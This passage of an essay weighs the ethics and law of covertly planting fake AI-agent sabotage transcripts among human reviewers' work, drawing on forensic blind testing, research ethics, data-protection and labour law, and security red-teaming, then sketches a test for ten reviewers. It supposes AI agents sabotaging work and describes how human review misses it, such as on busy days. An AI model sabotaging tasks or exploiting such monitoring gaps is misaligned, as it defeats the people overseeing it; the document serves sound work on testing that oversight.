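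Houston also does more than withhold information. Since 2017 its quality division has sent requests in the names of real police officers, with their permission. It then tells the officer about the test, so that an analyst who rings with a question won't find out from an officer who has never heard of the case. The officer presumably has to keep up the pretence. Analysts at least know that their employer runs such tests. At an AI lab, it would still be better to end the test when a reviewer starts asking questions.

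### Consent from someone on the payroll

Houston's analysts know about the tests but have not necessarily agreed to them. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) lists blind tests, direct observation and continuing education among the ways the centre monitors its staff's competence. A section can also count a blind test as a formal proficiency test if it documents this and sets the pass criteria in advance.

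A lab can honestly make tests a condition of the job, but it shouldn't call the result consent. A candidate who hears about the tests before accepting an offer has some choice. An employee of three years, whose shares or visa may depend on staying, has much less. When their manager asks whether they mind being tested, they may say no because that seems the only safe answer.

Miller and colleagues worry about a similar problem in medicine. In one study of pain, the patients' regular doctor was also the researcher who misled them. Miller and colleagues conclude that doctors shouldn't deceive their own patients in research, but that another clinician could. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's line manager should neither run the test nor ask for consent to it.

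The lab can make refusal safer by having somebody outside the company collect the answers. If three of the ten reviewers decline, that person can have the planted items sent only to the other seven reviewers, at about seven items each, and managers don't have to learn who received none. This will be difficult to keep secret in such a small team because colleagues talk to each other.

Refusals can also distort the result. Suppose seven members of a ten-person team accept the test and miss 30% of planted items, and the three who decline would have missed 60%. The team's real miss rate is then 39%. The lab can't know how many items the three would have missed, but it can publish the number of refusals next to the miss rate.

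A lab that can't tolerate refusals can stay honest by making planted items a stated condition of the job. For anything more, such as a false cover story, it needs consent that people are free to refuse. If it can't get that consent, it should do without the cover story.

### The psychologists' code

The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002) binds the association's members, so it applies to a lab's testing team only if the team includes a psychologist. It is still a useful standard, because psychologists have more experience of deceiving people for research than anyone else.

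The code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. It forbids deceiving people about research that psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Psychologists must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and must let participants withdraw their data.

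A separate standard on debriefing requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the results and to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. Psychologists can delay this for scientific or humane reasons if they take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that they have harmed a participant, they must take reasonable steps to limit the damage.

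For the ten reviewers, "the end of data collection" could mean the end of the year, so the code would let the lab wait until then to tell reviewers about items they missed. When a reviewer reports an item, their participation arguably ends, so the explanation is due then. The distress caused by an invented attack on a hospital might well count as severe, and if so, no scientific benefit would make the deception acceptable.

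The code also lets psychologists study job or organisational effectiveness in workplaces without consent, provided that they wouldn't expect the study to cause distress or harm, it puts nobody's employability at risk, and they keep the data confidential. A covert test that reports only the team's total could arguably qualify, but not if a manager could look up what each person had missed. The exception covers only consent, so the conditions on deception would still apply.

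The planned revision of the code may change these rules. Public comment on it closed in March 2025, according to the APA.

### The Common Rule

In the United States, the main law on research with people is the Common Rule, first published in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the Department of Health and Human Services and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it, then substantially revised it in 2017. The rule generally requires informed consent and approval by an ethics review board.

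eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention. Intervention includes changing the person's surroundings for research purposes, and putting a fake transcript in a reviewer's queue fits that description well.

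A review board can waive consent completely, or approve a form that leaves some things out, if the study meets five conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or routine tests.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or change.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it in anonymous form.
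- The waiver or change won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, participants get further information afterwards.

The second condition would cause the hypothetical lab the most trouble. If reviewers can know about a programme without knowing its timing, the lab can practicably run the test with some form of consent, and a board should hesitate to waive consent. The lab would have a better case for a waiver if it ran a one-off test of how its reviewers performed before any programme existed, but it would still have to meet the other conditions. A score that might affect somebody's promotion is hard to describe as minimal risk, and the lab could probably store the results without names. A board might prefer to keep the consent form and omit the details, which amounts to asking reviewers to agree in advance to be deceived.

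One exemption from most of the rule covers harmless behavioural interventions with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, painless, physically non-invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. A study that deceives participants about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they have agreed to be unaware or misled. Federal law thus already applies Wendler's idea to these studies.

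The exemption is narrower than it looks. In recommendations published by HHS (2017), an advisory committee suggested that "brief" should mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. By that standard, playing background music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks is harmless but doesn't qualify. A simulated dating app in which every student gets rejected doesn't qualify either, even if the students have agreed to some deception, because many would feel humiliated. The committee didn't object to ordinary performance anxiety or to an unsolvable word puzzle.

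Planting items among the ten reviewers' work for a year would fail the brevity requirement, and probably the one about embarrassment too. A blinded exercise lasting one afternoon could qualify if the lab protected the results or recorded them without names.

### When an internal check counts as research

A private lab that tests its own reviewers with its own money will usually be outside the Common Rule, because no federal agency is conducting, supporting or regulating the work as research. A test meant only to check whether the lab's own safeguard works may also not count as research, since it isn't designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

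HHS guidance on quality improvement in health care explains the second reason. If a group of hospitals introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks whether errors have fallen, it is collecting data for practical purposes, so the federal rules require neither board review nor consent. The group may be doing research if it tries an unproven treatment to establish scientifically how well it works. The National Institutes of Health's *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), which covers the agency's own projects, similarly considers whether the goal is an immediate internal improvement.

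Whether a test counts as research depends on what it is designed to do, not on whether the results are published. HHS points out that people publish accounts of things that aren't research, and that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. If the hypothetical lab plants its 50 items to decide whether it can rely on human review for its next model, the test looks like a quality check, even if the lab reports the miss rate in a safety document. If the lab also assigns reviewers at random to one of two kinds of summary, to learn which kind helps human reviewers in general, it is probably doing research. Many tests will have both purposes, and the lab will have an obvious reason to call them quality checks to avoid ethics review.

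Even a test that is clearly research comes under the rule only if the federal government is involved. A federal grant would bring it in. A university partner might too, because universities that take federal money promise to follow the rule for the research it covers, and many apply similar standards to all their research with people. A professor who helps to design the test or analyse identifiable results will normally have to ask the university's board. The lab should ask the board before it plants anything, since the board in the Minnesota case decided only after the researchers had sent their patches.

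A government body running a similar test could also fall outside the rule, because authorised operational activities that support national security don't count as research.

American labs can mostly avoid formal ethics review if they want to. Staff who review transcripts may still need protection, because a planted transcript affects them the same way whether the lab calls the test research or quality control. The federal rule on review boards is still a good model for voluntary review. It requires a board to have at least five members, including somebody who isn't a scientist and somebody with no other connection to the institution, and it bars members from voting on a project where they have a conflict of interest. An AI lab's safety team reviewing its own test would fail nearly all of these requirements.

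### Covert monitoring in Britain and the EU

A lab with reviewers in London or Dublin has to comply with data-protection law whether or not its test is research, because a record that a particular reviewer missed an item is personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart are still similar on the points relevant here.

Consent is a poor legal basis for such a test. Under Article 7 of the GDPR and the recitals that explain it, consent has to be freely given, and it usually isn't where there is a clear imbalance of power. The EU's data-protection authorities therefore regard most consent from employees as doubtful. A lab would more likely rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6, and would have to show that the test is necessary and that the reviewers' interests don't outweigh its own. It can still ask the reviewers to agree for ethical reasons.

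Article 5 requires the lab to be transparent, and Article 13 requires it to tell people what data it collects from them and why. Neither article obviously requires the lab to announce the date of each test. A staff notice could explain that the lab plants items, records the responses, shows managers only the total and deletes names after a fixed period. A completely secret test is much harder to reconcile with these duties. The law makes exceptions for detecting crime, but the hypothetical lab doesn't suspect its reviewers of anything.

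The UK Information Commissioner's Office's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers treats covert monitoring as justifiable only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and calls for senior approval and a risk assessment beforehand. A routine check of whether people are good at their jobs would be hard to justify on those grounds.

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers Britain as well as the EU's members, has reasoned similarly. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), about an employer that read an engineer's messages, the court asked among other things whether he had been warned in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket, but the manager had found serious losses and reasonably suspected theft, and the cameras ran for only ten days. The court added that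 the slightest suspicion of wrongdoing would not justify hidden cameras.

Those cases concerned employers who watched what staff did. A planted item is different because the lab creates the event, then records a decision it was always entitled to check. The lab could reasonably argue that this is less intrusive than reading private messages. Courts have rarely had to rule on such tests, so a lab can't be sure how they would treat one.

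After the test, each of the ten reviewers would also have the right under Article 15 to ask for a copy of their own results, so the lab can't promise that nobody will ever see them. Deleting the names early would solve this, but the lab has to wait until all ten have had a chance to see their results.

### Works councils in Germany

A German lab may have to negotiate with a works council, which employees can elect in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87(1), number 6, of the Works Constitution Act, management needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed to" broadly, so that it covers any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends.

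The hypothetical lab's review software records who approved which transcript and when, so it almost certainly qualifies. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Under section 94, the council must also approve any general principles for assessing staff, which would cover a scheme that scored reviewers on planted items.

The works council's rights may depend on whether results can be traced to anyone. In 2000 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a bank's works council had no right to a say when the bank hired another company to send test customers to some of its branches, because nobody could link the results to individual employees or groups of them. A lab with ten reviewers would struggle to use this argument, because its software logs names and even an anonymous total would reveal a lot about such a small group.

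Testing without the reviewers' knowledge would be even riskier. In 2017 the same court held that an employer couldn't use evidence from software that secretly recorded an employee's keystrokes, because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious breach of duty. Germany's own provision on employee data, section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, is uncertain because in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice set strict conditions for national rules of this kind, in a case about a nearly identical provision in Hesse.

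A works council can make prior agreement more credible. It could see the plan, keep the test dates secret and negotiate what happens to the scores. Its members bargain as a group, which puts them in a stronger position than one employee answering a manager's question. Not all of them are about to be tested, and German law protects them from dismissal more strongly than other staff, so they can refuse on behalf of reviewers who might not dare to. But the council's agreement isn't the consent of each reviewer, and the council could accept a test that some reviewers hate.

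### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mostly doesn't require tests of human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets an acceptable miss rate or a method for checking whether an overseer is competent. A covert test could provide evidence of competence, but so could an open exercise.

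These duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. Using an agent to write a lab's internal code isn't clearly one of them. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most testing before a product reaches the market.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses the Act lists. A lab should check the current text for the date rather than rely on older summaries.

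The test itself could bring a lab under the Act's high-risk rules, which cover AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the hypothetical lab had a model grade each reviewer's response to the planted items, that model might well be high-risk. The lab would then have to inform the reviewers and their representatives before using it at work. If a person scored the 50 responses instead, the lab would avoid the problem, and the scoring would take perhaps a day.

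Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55, including assessing and reducing systemic risks. If a lab names human review as a safeguard against such a risk, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that the review works. It is less clear how far these duties apply when a lab uses a model only internally, before any release. The Act's recitals suggest that purely internal use can be exempt if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The ten reviewers might be checking such a model, so it is unclear whether the law requires their review.

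## Rules for covert tests at AI labs

The law leaves AI labs fairly free to choose how they test their reviewers, so the labs will have to set most of the limits themselves. Economists, psychologists, bioethicists and security specialists have each worked out limits for their own fields. None of them were writing about AI labs, so their views apply to reviewers only by analogy, and some fit better than others.

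### Four positions

Some experimental economists would let researchers stay silent but never say anything false. Hey took this position, and Gneezy reports that Andreas Ortmann would prohibit deceptive acts of commission but allow a minimal set of omissions. A lab that followed this rule could hide the date of a test but couldn't invent a cover story. Its staff could believe whatever it told them, which matters most in an emergency. The rule also prevents one team's lie from harming other teams. Tim Cason, a former editor of the journal *Experimental Economics*, half-joked to Gneezy that he might publish a paper that used deception but would reject any later paper from the same laboratory.

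The main problem is that silence can mislead people too, and a rule strict enough to prevent that also prevents many tests. COBE Lab's *No-deception policy* (2020), which covers everyone in the Danish laboratory's participant pool, bans misleading people as well as lying to them. The Columbia Experimental Laboratory for the Social Sciences also counts intentional omissions and violations of default assumptions as deception. Reviewers assume that transcripts are real, so under Columbia's definition, a lab that had never mentioned tests would deceive them with its first fake transcript. Hersch thinks economists' own reasoning leads to a rule this strict.

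Ethics review boards usually decide case by case. *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, from Brigham Young University's review board, permits deception if the study involves no more than minimal risk, the deception is scientifically necessary, no honest alternative is practical, and the study ends with a clear debriefing. The American Psychological Association's code is similar. This approach lets a board tell a good reason from a bad one, but the people deceived get no say. A board that looks at one proposal at a time could also approve ten tests that each look harmless but together teach staff to distrust alarms.

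Wendler would allow deception only if people have agreed to it beforehand, as would Miller and colleagues. This gives reviewers a choice about something that is mostly not for their benefit. Miller and colleagues point out that people usually justify everyday deceptions, such as polite compliments, as good for the person deceived, whereas researchers deceive participants for the sake of science and society. They also worry that deception can corrupt those who practise it. A testing team that spends a year fooling its colleagues may start to find it easy. The drawbacks of requiring agreement are that some people will refuse, others will agree only because their employer asked, and the lab can't measure how people perform when they have never heard of a test.

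Security specialists treat covert tests as ordinary work within the employer's authority. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes tests in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* that run without the IT staff's knowledge but with upper management's full knowledge and permission, "with or without warning". TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for mock cyberattacks on financial firms, is stricter about secrecy. Under the *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), nobody outside a small control team should know about the test, and a firm that improperly tips off its defenders may not get its certificate.

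The best argument for testing staff without warning is that real attackers give none. NIST says that covert tests give a better picture of everyday security because administrators aren't unusually alert. The main drawback is that staff would have to complain to the same managers who authorised the test. The analogy with AI labs is also imperfect, because a mock cyberattack mostly shows how a whole organisation detects and responds to an attack, while a planted transcript measures one person's judgement.

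People in all four camps could probably accept a test if staff knew that such tests happened, nobody lied, and an outsider had approved the plan. They would disagree about a secret test at a lab that had never mentioned testing, and a lab can avoid that dispute by not running one. Security specialists would allow such a test, Wendler and Miller would not, a review board might go either way, and economists would argue about whether it was deception.

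### What to conceal and what to announce

A lab should use the least deception that will answer its question. Researchers who have to look for an honest design can often find one. Gneezy describes an experiment in which Eckel and Wilson had participants play against both real and simulated partners, told them that some were simulated, and paid them only for the game with the real partner. Columbia's laboratory recommends a related method called the conditional information lottery, in which people know that only one of several tasks is real but not which, so they have a reason to take each one seriously. An AI lab that tells its reviewers that some transcripts are fake is doing much the same thing.

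The weakness of this rule is that testers can always say a milder test would be unrealistic. They should therefore have to write down what the next milder option would fail to show, because an outsider can check that specific claim more easily than a general appeal to realism.

All staff whose work the lab might test should know that it runs tests. Airport screeners and Houston's forensic analysts already know that their employers test them. Hospitals that stage emergencies on working wards sometimes give similar notice. LITFL's *In Situ Simulation*, a guide on a medical education website, recommends telling the resuscitation team that a simulated emergency will take place soon, even before an impromptu drill.

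The lab then loses its baseline from before the programme. But a lab about to rely on human review mostly needs to know how well reviewers will perform next year, when the programme will still be running. If a lab had no evidence for its old safety claims, it can admit that it had none.

### Someone who always knows the truth

Every covert test needs a test controller, a named person who knows the test is running and can stop it. In the ECB's well-developed version of this role, a firm's board delegates the test to a control team lead. The lead has direct access to senior management and always has a back-up. The control team is as small as possible and independent of both the mock attackers and the defenders.

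Covert tests take a lot of staff time. The ECB estimates that the lead will spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test during the attack phase, which lasts 14 or 15 weeks. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Even a test of ten reviewers may need that many, because somebody has to be reachable whenever the reviewers are working. A lab that can't spare the staff can run an open exercise for an afternoon instead.

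Staff should treat every find as real until they hear from the controller. NIST describes a similar arrangement, in which a trusted third party makes sure staff verify that an attack is real before responding. Hospitals have the same problem with emergency calls. *In Situ Simulation Safety Briefing Checklist* (Brazil and Purdy, 2018) has the simulation team agree beforehand how the switchboard will tell simulated calls from real ones.

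Waiting for an answer could be disastrous if the sabotage is real, so staff at an AI lab should start containing the problem and call the controller at the same time, rather than follow NIST's order of events. If neither the controller nor the back-up answers within, say, five minutes, staff should carry on as though the sabotage were real, since at worst the lab pauses some agents unnecessarily.

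The controller's answer is useful only if everyone believes it, so nobody at the lab should falsely deny that something is a test when a safety decision depends on the answer. That includes nearly every question a reviewer might ask about a suspicious transcript, so it is simpler to ban all false denials. A manager who knows an item is planted could give the test away by refusing to answer. The lab can avoid this by not telling managers which items are planted. They can then truthfully say "I don't know, ask the controller" about both real and planted items.

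### What to plant, and how much

Planted items should be harmless, and the lab should be able to remove every one of them. A fake drug left on a ward could hurt a patient, so under Brazil and Purdy's checklist a named person accounts for fake medications. Teams using the British Columbia Simulation Network's *Pre and Post In Situ Simulation Safety Checklist* (2019) confirm after a drill that they have accounted for all the mock resources. In Houston, Hundl and colleagues kept planted fingerprints and DNA profiles out of the national databases.

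An AI lab could have a similar problem with fake transcripts. If one stayed in the archive, it could end up in the data used to train a monitor, or in the lab's count of real incidents. The controller should keep a list of planted items and check that every one is removed. Planted code should be harmless if run. Planted transcripts should describe finished work, so that a worried reviewer has no running agent to shut down. Reviewers may find these safer items easier to recognise as fakes, even if the lab has had them rated for realism.

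No outsider should become part of a test without agreeing to it. NIST advises testers to verify that the organisation controls the internet addresses on their list before testing begins. When a bank relies on an outside supplier, the ECB suggests that the bank speak confidentially to the supplier's senior managers and perhaps include some of the supplier's staff in the control team.

This rule limits what a lab can learn, because a good response to sabotage may involve warning another company. The lab can still practise giving that warning to a company that has agreed to receive it. This won't show how a surprised company would react, but the lab didn't set out to measure that.

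The lab also needs a cap on the number of planted items. Houston's target of 5% of casework was meant to give the centre enough data without overloading its analysts. At the hypothetical AI lab, 5% would mean 500 fakes a year and perhaps one real case, so almost everything that reviewers found would be fake. A lower cap makes the result less precise. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the planted items:

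| Planted items in a year | Plausible range for the true miss rate | Chance that a find is real |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% to 52% | 5% |
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 2% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 1% |

Increasing the number of items from 20 to 50 makes the estimate much more useful. A further increase to 100 helps less and halves the chance that a find is real, so 50 seems a reasonable cap for this lab.

### Faking misconduct

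A lab should never stage misconduct by a person to see who reports it. For example, a manager might ask a reviewer to delete a flag before a product launch, while the testing team waits to see whether the reviewer complains to the board. The reviewer would have to risk their career to report misconduct that was staged, and the manager would look guilty in the meantime.

This is the hardest rule to defend, because a manager who suppresses a real alarm could do more damage than a tired reviewer who misses one. Staff who suspected a loyalty test might even report more, for fear of failing it, but the people receiving the reports would have to question which ones were real. Staff might also stop taking their doubts to a confidential channel if they thought management was watching who used it. The lab can instead rehearse the situation openly with actors, survey staff anonymously on whether they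 would feel able to refuse, and check what happened to people who reported real problems. That evidence is weaker, but the lab can collect it without making the reporting channel less trustworthy.

Faking sabotage by an AI agent is different from faking misconduct by an employee because the lab isn't accusing a person. The lab should still check that the fake transcript doesn't make the project's owner look complicit.

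### What happens to the results

Managers should see results only for the whole team, and nobody should use them to discipline staff. NIST gives similar advice about social engineering tests, which try to trick staff into giving away information. It says organisations should use the results to improve security and "not to single out individuals". Houston, however, considers its programme a way to evaluate staff performance, according to Hundl and colleagues.

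A lab may feel it has to know if a reviewer is dangerously bad at the job, and five test items can occasionally show this. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 30% would miss all five only about once in 400 times, so five misses would be a real warning sign. The controller could then privately offer that reviewer help. If the lab wants to judge individuals, it can hold an open exercise with many more items and a pass mark announced in advance.

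The lab should set the date of the debriefing before the test starts, because testers can always find a reason to delay it and collect a little more data. After the debriefing, reviewers will know what the fakes looked like, so the lab has to write new ones for the following year. It can't be sure that the new ones are equally difficult, which makes it harder to tell whether reviewers have improved. The lab could hold back a few unseen items and have outside experts rate both sets for difficulty, but the comparison will still be rough.

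### Who should approve a test

Managers who test their own department have a reason to make the test easy, as the contractor at Y-12 did. A safety team that wants a bigger budget may prefer a harder or more deceptive one. Either group can get the result it wants by choosing which items to plant, without falsifying anything.

Even a careful test can involve some conflict of interest. In the exercise that Treutlein and colleagues describe, the human auditor also co-wrote the paper about it. He couldn't have learned from this role which models were saboteurs, but Anthropic still decided how well to hide the sabotage and whether to publish the result.

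NIST warns against making the person who conducts a formal assessment responsible for fixing what it finds. The ECB goes further by requiring a test manager from the supervising authority to validate the control team's membership and any later changes to it. A team lead from outside the firm can't also work for the companies carrying out the mock attack.

AI labs have no obvious equivalent to that authority, so they would have to create one. A small outside panel could approve or veto the plan, and the lab's managers couldn't override a veto. The panel should include somebody who has worked as a reviewer. Managers would explain why they need the test, but wouldn't vote. The panel would also approve the planted items and the scoring method, and the lab would promise beforehand to publish the result. The lab would presumably have to pay the panel, which would create a conflict of interest.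 Fixed terms would help, because the lab couldn't replace members who said no.

An outside panel can judge most of the plan without seeing confidential work, which limits the risk of leaks that may worry a lab. The lab may also object to the delay, but it can wait a few weeks for approval of a test that takes a year.

The panel could also ask people like the reviewers whether they would have agreed to the test. Athabasca University describes a method in which researchers give a full account of the study, including the deception, to people who won't take part, then ask whether they would have agreed to it. If more than perhaps 5% say no, the researchers should reconsider the study. The lab could ask former reviewers, but it won't have many. If the true refusal rate were 5%, about 36% of groups of 20 would contain nobody who refused, so the panel would learn more from people's reasons than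 from the count.

### What each rule costs

All these rules are proposals as far as AI labs are concerned, but most of them have some precedent elsewhere.

| Rule | Status | What the lab can no longer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use the least deception | Existing practice in psychology | How reviewers handle sabotage that only a cover story could make believable |
| Tell staff that tests occur | Existing practice in Houston and at airports | How reviewers performed before the programme |
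| Appoint a test controller | Existing practice in the ECB's framework | Nothing directly, though each person who knows could leak the test |
| Plant only harmless, removable items | Existing practice in hospitals and in Houston | Whether reviewers notice damage to a running system |
| Treat finds as real until the controller answers | Proposal, adapted from NIST's trusted third party | How the rest of the lab responds, if the controller ends the test at once |
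| Never falsely deny a test | Proposal | Whether a reviewer persists after false reassurance |
| Report by team, with no discipline | NIST advises something similar; Houston evaluates individuals | Which reviewers are weakest |
| Debrief by a fixed date | Existing practice in psychology | Exact changes from year to year, since the items have to change |
| Cap the number of items | Houston has a target, but a cap to protect real alarms is a proposal | Small differences, and how reviewers handle each kind of sabotage |
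| Involve no outsiders without consent | Partly existing practice in security testing | How unprepared outsiders respond |
| Never fake misconduct | Proposal | Whether staff would report a dishonest manager |

An announced shutdown drill can recover some of the lost information about how the rest of the lab responds. The ECB keeps more of it by letting a mock attack continue after the defenders notice it. Its control team stops an escalation only if it would cause unwanted harm to the business or improperly involve outsiders, such as when someone is about to shut down critical servers or go to the police. An AI lab should stop earlier, because reviewers have to trust the alarm system again the next day.

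### A test for ten reviewers

The hypothetical lab wants to know whether it can rely on human review as a main safeguard for its next model. It agrees with the outside panel that it will do so only if the test makes a miss rate above 40% implausible. On 1 January, it sends this notice to its ten reviewers:

"From 1 April, we will put some imitation sabotage among the transcripts you review. We won't say which items are imitations or when they will arrive. Treat anything you find as real, report it, and call the controller, who will always tell you the truth. Your manager will see only the team's total, and nobody may use your results to decide your pay, promotion or discipline. An outside panel has approved the plan. We will explain everything on 31 March next year. If you would rather not take part, tell the controller, who won't tell us."

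The three-month delay gives people time to stop thinking about the notice. The lab tells applicants about the tests before they accept a job. The controller works for an outside organisation and has a backup.

The controller plants 50 transcripts over the year at random intervals, about five for each reviewer. Each describes finished work on a project whose owner has agreed to be named. If a reviewer asks the owner about a planted transcript, the owner tells the truth and informs the controller. The controller counts the transcript as caught if the reviewer had spotted the sabotage before asking, and otherwise discards it. The controller removes each transcript once the reviewer has reported or approved it, and checks the list of planted transcripts every week.

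If reviewers catch 35 planted items and raise 200 false alarms, the controller will get about 235 calls, or roughly one per working day. In about 85% of them, the controller will answer that the item was not planted, so reviewers have no reason to assume that a call will reveal a test.

The lab also decides beforehand when not to run a test. *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety* (2018) recommends that hospitals identify the conditions under which they should cancel, postpone or move a drill, and LITFL suggests criteria such as the number of patients on the unit. The British Columbia Simulation Network's form leaves the final decision to the unit's leader, but the head of review at an AI lab couldn't decide without learning when the test items would arrive. Instead, the controller follows written criteria and plants no items during a real incident or when the queue is more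 than 50% longer than usual. Reviewers probably miss more on their busiest days, so the measured miss rate will be somewhat too low.

The controller ends the whole test if a planted item reaches an outsider, a reviewer becomes seriously distressed, or anyone dismisses a real alarm as a test. The panel then decides whether the lab may restart the test.

Reviewers who report a planted item learn the truth within minutes. On 31 March, the controller tells all ten how the team did, and anyone can get their own results in private. A week later, the testers and reviewers go through the items together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes similar sessions, in which the mock attackers and the defenders collaborate after the test. Reviewers can explain what made an item look harmless, and nobody has to say which ones they missed. The controller deletes the names a month later,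 after everyone has had a chance to ask for their results.

The lab then publishes a short statement:

"Ten reviewers took part and none declined. They knew we run tests, but not when. They missed 15 of 50 planted items, or 30%, and the true rate is plausibly between 19% and 44%. They wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary transcripts. We planted nothing on the busiest days. Real sabotage may also be harder to spot than our imitations."

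The plausible range extends above 40%, so the lab can't rely on human review as a main safeguard for the new model and has to add another safeguard before using it.
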